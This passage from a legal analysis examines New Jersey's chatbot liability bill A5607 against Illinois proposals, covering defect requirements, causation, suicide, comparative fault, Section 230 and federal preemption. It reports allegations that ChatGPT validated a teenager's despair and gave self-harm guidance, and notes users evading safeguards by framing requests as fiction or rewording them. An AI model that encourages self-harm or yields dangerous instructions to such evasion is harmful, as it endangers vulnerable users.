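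That comparison is the best evidence for the narrow reading in Illinois, and A5607 appears to lack one. But A5607 is tied more closely to existing law. Its classification applies to product liability actions generally, while the Illinois classification begins "For purposes of this Act" and so applies only within the bill. Illinois product law also comes mostly from judges, so H.B. 5044 would not conflict with a comprehensive statute like New Jersey's. An Illinois court could therefore adopt the broad reading more easily than a New Jersey court could.

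A single statement by Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, the Illinois sponsor, supported both readings. She told colleagues in May that chatbot companies should meet "exactly the same standard we apply to any other dangerous product", according to Illinois House Democrats, and added that a company whose chatbot causes real harm bears real responsibility, "full stop". At the same hearing, a deputy state attorney general supported the bill because companies should answer for the "design and marketing" of their products, The Center Square reported. Defect claims usually concern design and marketing.

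Opponents and defence lawyers have not agreed on a reading either. NetChoice treated H.B. 5044 as absolute liability. Warnick (2026), a product liability lawyer, writes in *Illinois Widens Reach of Product Liability for a New Generation of Products* that the Illinois proposals would mostly "extend existing liability" to new kinds of defendant. On that view, companies would face the same law as manufacturers. Warnick's description deserves somewhat more weight because NetChoice, an industry group, has an obvious reason to describe a bill it opposes in the most alarming terms.

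No court will interpret H.B. 5044 soon. The House assigned it to a civil judiciary committee on 4 March and returned it to the Rules Committee on 27 March, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026). Warnick calls the return to Rules the usual sign that a bill has stalled for the session. The hearing on 4 May covered the subject but did not revive the bill.

### A rare answer that nobody could prevent

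Suppose a user asks how to store home-made garlic oil, and the chatbot tells her it will keep for weeks on the counter. Garlic stored in oil at room temperature can develop the toxin that causes botulism. She gets botulism and spends two months on a ventilator. The provider had tested the chatbot on thousands of similar questions and told users to check food-safety answers against an official source. The chatbot answers this question correctly 999,999 times in a million, and no known method would do better.

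On the broad reading, she wins if she proves that she followed the answer and that the oil made her ill. The provider's testing and the state of the technology are irrelevant.

On the narrow reading, her design claim fails because no safer design was feasible, and the specific warning probably defeats a warning claim. But the Act also treats a product as defective if it differs from "otherwise identical units", and she could argue that her answer did, because almost everyone else who asked the question received a safe one. She could compare her answer to the one bottle in a million that explodes, for which even a careful bottler is liable. If a court accepted this comparison, section 3's defences would not help the provider, so she would win on the narrow reading too. The dispute over Section 4 would then matter much less for wrong answers.

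The comparison probably fails, because every user has the same software and it performed as well as the provider expected. Section 4 would classify the chatbot as the product, and each answer is only its output. Still, a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly try the argument, and the narrow reading may not protect providers from every claim over an unpreventable error.

### An accurate answer that a user acts on dangerously

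In another case, a man asks how long people can hold their breath underwater. The chatbot correctly answers that a few trained divers have exceeded ten minutes, and adds that swimmers can black out without warning and should never practise alone. He practises alone in a pool that evening, loses consciousness and suffers permanent brain damage.

He has no realistic claim on the narrow reading, because the answer was true, the warning covered the danger, and refusing such questions would make a chatbot less useful without making it noticeably safer. On the broad reading, none of this affects the provider's duty. He was a user, he was injured, and he can say that he would not have tried it without the answer.

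The provider would probably still win, but only by persuading a court that the man's own decision, not the chatbot, was the legal cause of the injury. The publisher of an encyclopedia containing the same sentence would not have to make that argument. Without a defect requirement, courts would have to rely almost entirely on causation to separate injuries that a provider should pay for from injuries that merely followed a conversation. Courts avoid interpretations that lead to absurd results, so a provider would point to cases like this one to oppose the broad reading. The man's lawyer could fairly reply that ordinary causation rules prevent the absurdity, but the provider would still have to pay to litigate each case.

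### The better reading, and amendments that would settle it

The text slightly favors the narrow reading. If the liability clause stood alone and included the words "any injury", the broad reading would be the natural one. But Section 4 would also use a term from an existing New Jersey statute to place chatbots in a category that the statute governs, and that statute covers claims under any legal theory. The reasonable-care clause has a well-known source that requires a defect. A legislature that wanted chatbots to face stricter liability than cars or medicines would probably say so directly. Still, a judge who gave more weight to the missing word "defect" and to the bill's later date could adopt the broad reading without obvious error.

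Leaving the choice to the courts has a drawback, because an answer from the state Supreme Court could take years. Until then, the two sides would negotiate settlements based on the odds of each reading. Suppose an injury is worth $4 million, causation is clear, and no defect is provable. Before legal costs, the claim is worth $4 million under the broad reading and nothing under the other. If both sides see a 40 percent chance that a court will adopt the broad reading, they would value the claim at about $1.6 million.

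Adding one phrase to the bill would establish the narrow reading, by making a provider liable for an injury caused "by a defect in its chatbot", as defined in the Products Liability Act. Establishing the broad reading would require a sentence stating that a user need not prove a defect and that sections 2 and 3 of the Act do not apply. The sponsors would then have to defend absolute liability openly, and might lose the votes of legislators such as Carol Murphy, who supported the bill in committee with reservations.

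Illinois's Senate Bill 3590 is a more detailed model. As Warnick describes it, the bill allows suits against AI developers for defective design, inadequate instructions or warnings, and breach of an express warranty. It also presumes a defect when a business that deploys a high-impact system has not done documented testing and risk management, though the business can rebut the presumption. New Jersey could apply a similar presumption to chatbot providers. A user without access to the provider's records would then have a realistic chance of proving a defect, and a provider that had tested its chatbot properly could still defend itself.

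## Which injuries would count, and what caused them

On either reading of Section 4, an injured person would have to prove that they suffered a kind of injury the law recognises and that the chatbot caused it. These two requirements could decide many cases, particularly those about mental illness and suicide.

### What the Products Liability Act counts as harm

The Act covers claims for "harm", a term that includes "personal physical illness, injury or death", emotional harm, mental anguish, pain and suffering, and physical damage to any property except the product. The definition also includes losses that derive from any of these, such as a husband's loss of his wife's companionship, but not financial loss alone.

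The leading case on this definition is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Sinclair v. Merck & Co., Inc.* (2008). Merck had withdrawn its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a study found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it. The plaintiffs had taken Vioxx for at least six consecutive weeks. None of them claimed to be ill, but they feared they had had undetected "silent" heart attacks and wanted Merck to pay for tests. The court had once approved similar payments for people whose wells were contaminated by a leaking landfill, but it refused to do so under the Act. The vote was five to one, according to the legal blogger Bexis (2008), who quotes the central sentence: "We read our PLA to require a physical injury." By the same logic, healthy people who had spent months talking to a chatbot known to encourage delusions could not make its provider pay for psychiatric check-ups.

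*Sinclair* is less clear about a user who develops a serious mental illness but has no bodily injury. Read literally, the sentence Bexis quotes would exclude the claim. But the Act lists emotional harm separately, and the Vioxx plaintiffs did not rely on that item. The law firm Gibbons describes the decision more narrowly, as holding that the "injury" part of the definition requires a physical injury, not just an economic one. A user with psychosis could argue that the illness is emotional harm, or that it is a physical illness because it affects the brain. The provider would reply that the Act compensates emotional harm only when it accompanies a physical injury.

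### Whether "injury" in the bill would reach further

Neither the published accounts of A5607 nor the June edition of the model bill that Fairplay published gives a definition of "injury". On the narrow reading, the Act's list would probably apply, because the claim would be an ordinary product liability action. On the broad reading, judges would have to define the word themselves, and lawyers use it for anything from a broken leg to the loss of a legal right.

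The model bill gives some support to a broad reading. It treats a breach of its privacy or disclosure rules as "an injury in fact to a user", even if the breach physically hurts no one. However, that phrase comes from the rules on who can sue, so it is weak evidence of which injuries Section 7 covers. EPIC's testimony on A5607 listed financial scams and damage to reputation among the harms of chatbots, but did not tie each of them to the liability provision.

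A legislature can explicitly cover lost money in a chatbot liability bill. The New York State Assembly's pending *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025), for example, would impose liability for misleading or incorrect chatbot information that causes "financial loss or other demonstrable harm".

| What happens | Harm under the Act? | "Injury" in a wide sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A user dies by suicide | Yes | Yes |
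| A user develops psychosis but has no bodily injury | Uncertain after *Sinclair* | Probably |
| A user comes to depend on a chatbot for company | Probably not, without an illness | Uncertain |
| A wrong drug dose damages a user's liver | Yes | Yes |
| A user loses savings by following bad investment advice | No | Possibly |
| A chatbot falsely tells an employer that an applicant has a criminal record | No | Possibly, but the applicant may not be a "user" |

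Emotional dependence would be particularly hard to claim damages for. The model defines it as relying on a chatbot as a "primary source of emotional support or social connection". That could describe a lonely widower who is happier than before, as well as a teenager who has stopped seeing friends. The model's safety rules cover dependence, but its liability section does not mention it. A court would probably want evidence of a more definite injury, such as a diagnosed illness.

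Judges would also have reason to doubt that "injury" includes financial losses or harm from false statements. Product law generally leaves purely financial losses to contract and fraud law. A person harmed by a false statement can sue for defamation, which normally requires proof of some fault. If "injury" covered both, a provider could owe damages for any losing stock tip or false biography, however careful it had been, and legislators would probably have said so if they had intended that.

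The bill may be narrower than the Act on property damage. If a user follows a chatbot's wiring instructions and his kitchen burns down but he is unhurt, the damage counts as harm under the Act, but it is harder to call it an "injury to a user", the bill's phrase.

### Injured people who never used the chatbot

Suppose a father asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give his two-year-old. He gives the dose it recommends, which is ten times too high, and the child's liver fails. As Giella quotes it, the bill's duty is to prevent injury to "a user". The child wasn't using the chatbot, so the child would have a claim under Section 4 only if New Jersey adopted the model's definition of a user as any natural person. The child could still bring an ordinary product claim, because New Jersey courts allow bystanders to sue over defective products, but would have to prove a defect. Without the model's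 definition, an adult who poisoned himself by following the same advice would, on the broad reading, have a better claim than the child.

The pending federal suit over Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his suspicions of her, raises a more severe version of the same problem. If a law like Section 4 applied to such a case, the son's estate could sue under it because he was a user, but the estate of the mother he killed might have to prove a defect. Replacing "a user" with "any person" would remove this anomaly, but it would also expose providers to claims from anyone a user might hurt.

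Unlike other non-users, relatives of a dead user can usually sue for their losses from the death, and the estate can bring the claim the user could have brought if he had lived. Both claims depend on the injury to the user, so the relatives would not need to have used the chatbot themselves.

### Factual cause and proximate cause

Causation has two parts. Factual cause concerns whether the chatbot contributed to the injury. Proximate cause concerns whether the connection is close enough to justify liability, which depends largely on whether that kind of harm was reasonably foreseeable.

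The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Judy Komlodi v. Anne Picciano, M.D.* (2014) describes the state's two tests of factual cause. If there is only one possible cause, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. If several causes may have combined, the plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, meaning one that was not "remote, trivial or inconsequential". The first test would apply to the user who mixed bleach and ammonia, because the chatbot's answer is the only likely reason he did it. The second would apply to the family of a user who was depressed, had just lost his job and talked to a chatbot every night, so they would not have to prove that the chatbot was the main cause.

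The substantial-factor test gives juries a lot of freedom. In *Komlodi*, a doctor prescribed a patch of the painkiller fentanyl to a woman she knew was abusing drugs and alcohol. The woman swallowed the contents of the patch, stopped breathing and suffered permanent brain damage. The jury found that the doctor had fallen below the professional standard and had increased the risk to her patient, but that the increased risk was not a substantial factor in the injury, so the family received nothing. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had explained causation badly, in part by mixing the two tests.

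Causation should be fairly easy to prove for a wrong drug dose, but much harder for suicide or psychosis. In a dosing case, the chat log shows the chatbot's answer, blood tests show the overdose, and few people would choose such a dose for another reason.

### Proving causation when the user was already ill

The best-known suit over a chatbot and a suicide is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old boy brought in California after he died in April 2025. According to Product Law Perspective, a law firm's blog, the parents allege that over several months ChatGPT validated their son's despair and gave him increasingly specific guidance on self-harm. They also allege that it did not intervene even after he showed it evidence of a physical injury, and that it helped him draft a suicide note. They are suing for wrongful death and, under both strict liability and negligence, for defective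 design and failure to warn. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it blamed the boy's misuse of the product and pointed to risk factors that predated his use of it. No court had ruled on whether the parents' allegations were true when a San Francisco judge ordered that suits over ChatGPT be coordinated in February 2026.

According to the same account, the boy was already in a mental health crisis when the conversations took place. People in such a crisis may look for a chatbot to talk to, so heavy use can be a symptom of an illness as well as a cause, and timing alone is weak evidence that a chatbot caused harm. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. To link her chatbot use to her death in court, her family would need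 evidence from the conversations.

Statistics may not be enough to prove causation either. Suppose that among 100,000 users with severe depression, 300 would attempt suicide in a year without a chatbot, and 500 do so with one. The chatbot caused 200 of the attempts, but the chance that it caused any particular one is only 40 percent. If the families had no other evidence, none could show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their relative's attempt, so all 500 claims would fail, including the 200 that were justified.

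New Jersey relaxes this rule for some patients. If a doctor negligently fails to treat an existing disease such as cancer, the patient need only show that the negligence increased the risk of harm and that the increased risk was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant must then prove how much of the damage the disease would have caused anyway. But in *Komlodi* the court said this approach suits diseases that progress on their own, and refused to apply it where the patient's own act had caused the injury. A chatbot company would rely on that distinction in a suicide case.

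Claimants have an advantage over most people who sue over a product, because a chat log can record, minute by minute, what the user said about his state of mind and how the chatbot responded. If he wrote that he was going to call his sister and the chatbot persuaded him not to, the log is strong evidence that the conversation affected what he did. It is weaker evidence if the chatbot only failed to suggest help, because the jury would have to guess whether he would have accepted it.

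Neither side can settle causation by rerunning the conversation, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time and a long conversation can branch at every reply. An expert could run the same messages a thousand times and report how often a safer version responded differently, but that rate wouldn't establish what the safer version would have said in the user's one conversation. The provider may also have replaced the original model by the time an expert runs the test.

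The bill's two-year limit on keeping chat logs could make this evidence harder to find. Adults in New Jersey normally have two years to sue over an injury, but children normally have until two years after they turn 18. A provider might have to delete a 14-year-old's conversations when she was 16, although she could sue until she was 20. She could save a copy herself, and a provider that expected a lawsuit would normally have to preserve the evidence, but neither helps if nobody suspects the chatbot did harm.

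Other states have proposed more direct help with causation. AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead* describes a New York proposal that would presume a companion chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless its operator proved otherwise. Evenly balanced evidence would then favour the user. The same article reports that California bars operators of companion chatbots from using an "autonomous harm" defence, which would blame the AI for acting on its own. The accounts of A5607 mention neither measure. A presumption about causation might help families in cases like *Raine* more than removing the reasonable-care defence would.

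### Suicide as an intervening act

Even if a chatbot contributed to a suicide, the provider could argue that the user's decision to die was an intervening act that broke the chain of causation. American courts traditionally accepted this argument in most cases. New Jersey's courts look at whether the defendant should have foreseen the danger and whether the suicide was a free choice or a result of the person's illness.

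The main authority is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Cowan v. Doering* (1988). Marilyn Cowan, a nurse, overdosed on sleeping pills in June 1981. Richard Doering, a doctor she was having a relationship with, had prescribed the pills even though he knew she had overdosed before. Staff at Valley Hospital put her in intensive care, where she tried to remove her tubes and restraints. That night she jumped from a second-storey window and permanently injured her back. A jury awarded her $600,000 against Doering, two nurses and the doctor treating her, and assigned Doering half of the responsibility.

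The defendants argued that the jury should have been allowed to reduce the award because Cowan was partly at fault. The court rejected this by five votes to two, because the defendants knew that she might hurt herself and their duty included protecting her from that danger. The jury could still consider the jump when it decided on proximate cause. If Cowan had acted freely, for reasons unconnected with her disorder, her act might have broken the chain of causation. The jury decided that it had not, and the court agreed that the danger was clearly foreseeable. The two dissenting justices thought that the jury might have seen the jump as a calculated gesture and should have been allowed to hold her to whatever care she was capable of taking.

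A family suing under Section 4 would argue that the bill creates the same kind of duty. The bill would require a provider to ensure that its chatbot does not injure users, and the accounts of it mention no exception for self-harm. It would also require providers to assess risks to users every month. In *Cowan*, the court discussed a Kentucky case about a hospital that had left a screen off a window in its psychiatric ward, though a state regulation required one. The Kentucky court refused to let a patient's own carelessness bar her claim against the hospital, because that would have defeated the purpose of the regulation. If New Jersey's Attorney General issued rules telling providers to reduce the risk of suicide, families could make a similar argument.

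Providers would answer that they are not hospitals. Cowan's doctors and nurses knew her history and had accepted responsibility for her, while a chatbot company's employees have never met its millions of users. The Supreme Court of New Jersey applied the *Cowan* rule to an elderly patient who had fallen off a stretcher in *Tobia v. Cooper Hospital University Medical Center* (1994), but it has been reluctant to go much further. Two years later, in *Del Tufo v. Twp. of Old Bridge*, a case about a man who died of a cocaine overdose in police custody, the court distinguished the health-care cases and refused to treat drug abusers like elderly or mentally ill patients.

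*Cowan* would help a family most if the user had repeatedly told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and the provider's software had flagged the messages. The provider would then have had much the same information about the user as the hospital had about Cowan. A court would still have to decide whether a provider "knows" something that only its software has processed. If the court decided that it doesn't, a company could avoid responsibility by making sure that no employee read the flagged messages.

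### Comparative fault in product cases

Comparative fault reduces or bars an injured person's recovery according to his share of the fault. If a user's loss is $1 million and the jury finds him 30 percent at fault, he receives $700,000. Under the New Jersey statute that the court applied in *Komlodi*, he can recover as long as his negligence was not greater than the defendant's. He would therefore receive $500,000 if he were 50 percent at fault and nothing at 51 percent.

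The statute applies to product claims, but a user's fault counts less often in them than in ordinary negligence cases. *Cowan* notes, citing *Suter*, that ordinary carelessness is no defence when it relates directly to the defect that caused the injury. New Jersey courts generally reduce damages in product cases only if the user knew of the particular danger and unreasonably chose to face it. If a defect made a chatbot overstate a drug dose tenfold, a user who failed to check the label would probably recover in full. If he had read the label, understood that the dose could destroy his liver and taken it anyway, the jury could reduce his damages.

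Workers have even more protection under product law. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), the maker of an industrial machine without adequate safety devices could not blame the injured worker, because his mistake was "the very eventuality the safety devices were designed to guard against". Workers have less protection outside product law. In a later negligence case, the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a jury may consider a worker's unreasonable decision to face a known risk even if he had no real choice about how to do the job. An employee whose company told him to follow a chatbot's instructions for handling chemicals would therefore prefer a product claim to a negligence claim.

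A user's age or mental illness also affects how much fault a jury can assign to them. The court in *Cowan* held that mentally ill plaintiffs owe themselves only the care they are capable of taking, and compared this to the rule for children. A jury would not expect a delusional user or a 13-year-old to question a chatbot's advice as a healthy adult would.

The broad reading of Section 4 would make comparative fault difficult to apply. Courts normally compare the user's fault with the defendant's. A provider that took all reasonable care and offered a chatbot without a defect has no fault, so even a slightly careless user would be more at fault and would recover nothing. That would largely defeat the purpose of making careful providers liable. To avoid this result, a court would have to compare how much each side contributed to the injury or disregard the user's carelessness altogether, though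 the legislature could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

### Misuse and evasion of safeguards

Industry groups worry about users who cause their own injuries. In testimony on the Illinois bill, NetChoice objected that the text does not clearly define when a provider has caused an injury through its chatbot, and cited misuse as an example. The omission matters less than it seems to, because statutes on injuries rarely define causation and courts have rules for deciding it.

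Under those rules, misuse protects a provider only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. In *Komlodi*, the Supreme Court explained that a patient's deliberate misuse of a drug could not be a superseding cause if the doctor should have foreseen it. A user can get a chatbot to discuss a forbidden subject by saying that the answer is for a novel. Providers know about this trick and test for it, so a court would probably treat it as foreseeable. A user who stole a copy of the model, removed its safeguards and ran it on his own computer would have a much weaker claim.

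Evading a safeguard can also count as comparative fault, since it suggests the user knew the subject was dangerous. A healthy adult who kept rewording a question until the chatbot explained how to make a toxic gas, and then inhaled some, could easily bear more than half the fault. A suicidal teenager who did the same might bear little or none. If preventing self-harm were part of the provider's duty, as it was in *Cowan*, her persistence would be one of the dangers the safeguard was meant to handle.

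## Limits set by federal law and the Constitution

A provider with no defence under New Jersey law could still have one under federal law, which overrides state law where the two conflict. New Jersey's legislature can abolish a defence created by the state's own courts or statutes, such as reasonable care, but not one that comes from Congress or the US Constitution. Chatbot companies could base a federal defence mainly on a 1996 statute on online services or the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Congress could give them another defence by overriding state AI laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026.

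### Section 230 and whose words a chatbot produces

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that other people supply. It bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of that information and blocks state-law claims that would do so. If a Facebook user posts a dangerous recipe and a reader follows it, the reader can sue the person who posted it but generally not Facebook. A service loses this protection for information it helped create, because the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a source of it.

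Section 230 usually does not protect a chatbot's answer, because the model composes new sentences instead of passing on what someone else wrote. A provider could argue that other people supplied the content, since the model learned from their text and the user's question prompted the answer. But a woman who asks how to store garlic oil has not supplied the advice she receives.

The Section 230 defence is stronger when a chatbot passes on someone else's words, for example by searching the web and quoting a hobbyist's page. NetChoice warned that the Illinois bill's definition of a chatbot could cover a page of Google search results. Even if it did, Section 230 would protect Google against claims over extracts from other people's websites.

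A business that offers another company's chatbot may have a stronger Section 230 defense than the developer. For example, a pharmacy chain with such a chatbot in its app could argue that the answers came from the developer. If a court agreed, Section 230 would defeat a Section 4 claim against the pharmacy. If the pharmacy wrote the chatbot's instructions or gave it the pharmacy's own data, the customer could reply that the pharmacy helped develop the answers.

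The most important precedent for New Jersey is *Anderson v. TikTok*, which the Third Circuit decided in August 2024. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of the challenge to her. The trial court held that Section 230 barred her mother's suit because another user had made the video. The Third Circuit revived the suit, reasoning that TikTok's recommendations were its own expressive activity and that Section 230 covers only information from others.

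If recommending someone else's video is a company's own expression, writing an answer should be too. The court suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video, and a provider could argue that chatbot users likewise ask for their answers. This distinction mainly helps a chatbot that quotes its sources, because a search on TikTok returns other people's videos. *Anderson* binds the federal trial court in New Jersey but not state judges, though they usually give the Third Circuit's decisions on federal law serious weight.

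Courts have had little occasion to apply Section 230 to generative AI. Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over false accusations of sexual assault by its Bard chatbot. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The Regional Court of Munich came closer to the Section 230 question when it treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *liability* page. The system had linked two publishers to scams, a connection that appeared in none of the sources it cited. The ruling has no authority in New Jersey, but its reasoning fits Section 230's definition of an information content provider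 well.

Social media companies can argue that a user was addicted to other people's content and not to their platforms. Meta did so when it asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn a verdict over harm to a young woman's mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Most chatbot providers cannot make this argument when a user becomes dependent on the chatbot itself.

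Even a good Section 230 defence may have become more expensive to use. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects the defence. The court treated Section 230 as protection from liability, not from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticises that distinction. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects the ruling to lead to long and costly lawsuits. It does not bind courts in New Jersey, but parties in the state's own courts already need permission for most appeals before a final judgment.

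### Whether liability for a chatbot's words punishes speech

The reasoning in *Anderson* weakens a provider's Section 230 defence but could strengthen its free-speech defence. TikTok lost Section 230 protection because its recommendations were its own expression, and the First Amendment protects a company's own expression.

A court order to pay damages is an exercise of state power, so a New Jersey court that makes a company pay for what its chatbot wrote penalises the words much as a fine would. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning for libel awards in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it let states set their own standard for libel claims by private individuals, as long as the standard required some fault. Section 4 does not require fault, so *Gertz* would be a serious obstacle to a claim over a false biography, even if courts read "injury" to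 include damage to reputation.

Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and not conduct, and that the alternative is to let the government determine which answers AI may give. This does not require a chatbot to have rights, because the company has speech rights and its users have a right to receive information. Companies also compare chatbot output to video games and to content moderation on social media, both of which courts have protected, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*

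Opponents reply that speech requires someone who means to communicate something. The same article quotes a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who wrote that a language model's text "is not grounded in communicative intent". Nobody at the company chose or saw the sentence that hurt the user. But a company that trains its chatbot to discourage self-harm or avoid taking sides in elections does intend it to express some things and not others. Readers may also value accurate information whether or not anyone meant to convey it. The absence of a human author seems to weaken the free-speech defence but not defeat it.

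In *Rodgers*, the case about the bail algorithm, the Third Circuit noted that extending strict liability to the distribution of ideas would raise "serious First Amendment concerns", but it did not rule that the Constitution forbids such liability. The court treated the concern as one reason to keep information outside the definition of a product. A5607 would rule out that approach for chatbots by making them products. Because courts prefer readings that avoid constitutional problems, a judge could still consider the concern when interpreting the rest of Section 4, which would favour requiring a defect.

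Plaintiffs answer that their claims concern how a company built its product, not the ideas it expressed. The judge in *Garcia* accepted this distinction for the product claims, but she also had to consider whether the characters' words were protected speech. In May 2025 she ruled that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She left the question open, and the parties settled before a final ruling.

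Columbia Journalism Review found no definitive guidance from the courts as of July 2026. A ruling on social media helps plaintiffs somewhat. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on algorithmic feeds for children and told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict "interesting" content are not protected speech. But the ruling fits poorly with the reasoning in *Anderson*, and ranking other people's posts is less like speech than writing an answer, as a chatbot does.

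The litigation over the Florida State University shooting could produce a more direct answer. A victim's widow has argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A judge who agreed could dismiss that suit without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers are speech.

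### Dangerous instructions and a missing crisis safeguard

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to make fireworks at home, gets accurate instructions, and loses three fingers following them. Section 230 would not protect the provider unless the chatbot had taken the instructions from someone else's page. The First Amendment might, because the man's complaint is about true information that he could have found in a library book. He could argue that the defect was a missing filter, but the filter's only purpose would have been to withhold that information.

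This protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers, and a chatbot provider would be unlikely to do the same. The man's claim would be somewhat stronger if the chatbot had coached him through each step and urged him to continue when he hesitated, since this looks less like publishing a book.

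Now suppose that another provider has not designed its chatbot to recognise suicidal users. A woman tells the chatbot that she has chosen a date to kill herself, and it carries on with the role-play she had started. She survives an attempt with permanent injuries. Section 230 again gives the provider little protection, because her claim does not depend on anyone else's information. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a speeding car, because the claim concerned the company's own design rather than another user's posts.

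The free-speech defence is also weaker in her case. A provider can detect a crisis and stop a role-play without suppressing any particular idea. It might object that liability for failing to show a crisis line number would force it to speak, but in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about compulsory notices in pregnancy centres, the Supreme Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. The provider would have a stronger argument if it said that what the chatbot wrote during the role-play caused the injury, because the claim would then be about speech again.

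A defect requirement would make both claims easier to defend as claims about design. The user would have to identify a flaw, such as the missing safeguard, and the judge could then ask whether fixing it would suppress an idea. The broad reading of Section 4 would require no flaw, and most chatbots can injure people only through what they write. A rule that makes a company pay for harmful words alone is hard to describe as a rule about design. A court could refuse to apply Section 4 to some claims and enforce it in others, but sponsors who wanted absolute liability would take a larger constitutional risk.

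### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can override state law on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. The main attempts to override state AI laws in the past year have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

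President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order cannot repeal a New Jersey statute, but the state could face a lawsuit or lose broadband money if it enacted A5607. The order also called for a legislative proposal to override state AI laws, with an exception for child safety. That exception would probably not cover all of Section 4, because the section applies to users of every age. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

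In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind judges, so a provider would still have to persuade a court that Section 4 conflicts with a federal statute or regulation. That would be difficult while there is no federal safety standard for chatbots.

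The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The litigation might have tested these theories, but no court has ruled on them there, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced the act with a law based on notices.

A federal statute would be a more serious threat to A5607. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would preempt state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those related to AI development. A provider could argue that these include laws on liability for a chatbot's design, while an injured user would reply that Section 4 concerns harm from a finished product.

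Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is more specific. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. That list does not include compensation for injuries, so A5607's website disclosures and monthly risk assessments would be more exposed to preemption than its liability provision.

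The bill would also preserve generally applicable law, rules for deployers (businesses that use AI systems) and protections for minors. An ordinary claim under the Products Liability Act would count as generally applicable law. Section 4 might not, because it names chatbots, though on the narrow reading it would only place them under the rules for other products. The exception for minors might save a 14-year-old's claim but not an adult's. An explicit exception for tort claims would protect users more reliably, though not completely. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag because the suit conflicted with a federal rule giving carmakers a choice of restraints, even though the statute behind the rule preserved common-law liability.

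In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. There would be a good argument that Section 4 survives such a law, since few rules protect users more than liability that applies even when a defendant took all reasonable care. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and any bills the current Congress has not passed will lapse then.

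Three bills specifically on chatbots face the same deadline. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the KIDS Act as having passed the House, and the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act as having passed committee. If Congress enacted one, its wording on state law could affect Section 4 more than the FRONTIER Act's would, because it would regulate the same products as Section 4.

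### The proposed AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin (D) and Josh Hawley (R) introduced the AI LEAD Act, S. 2937, which would create federal product liability for AI. The bill treats AI systems as products and covers far more than chatbots, including software that makes predictions or recommendations. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), it would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court within four years.

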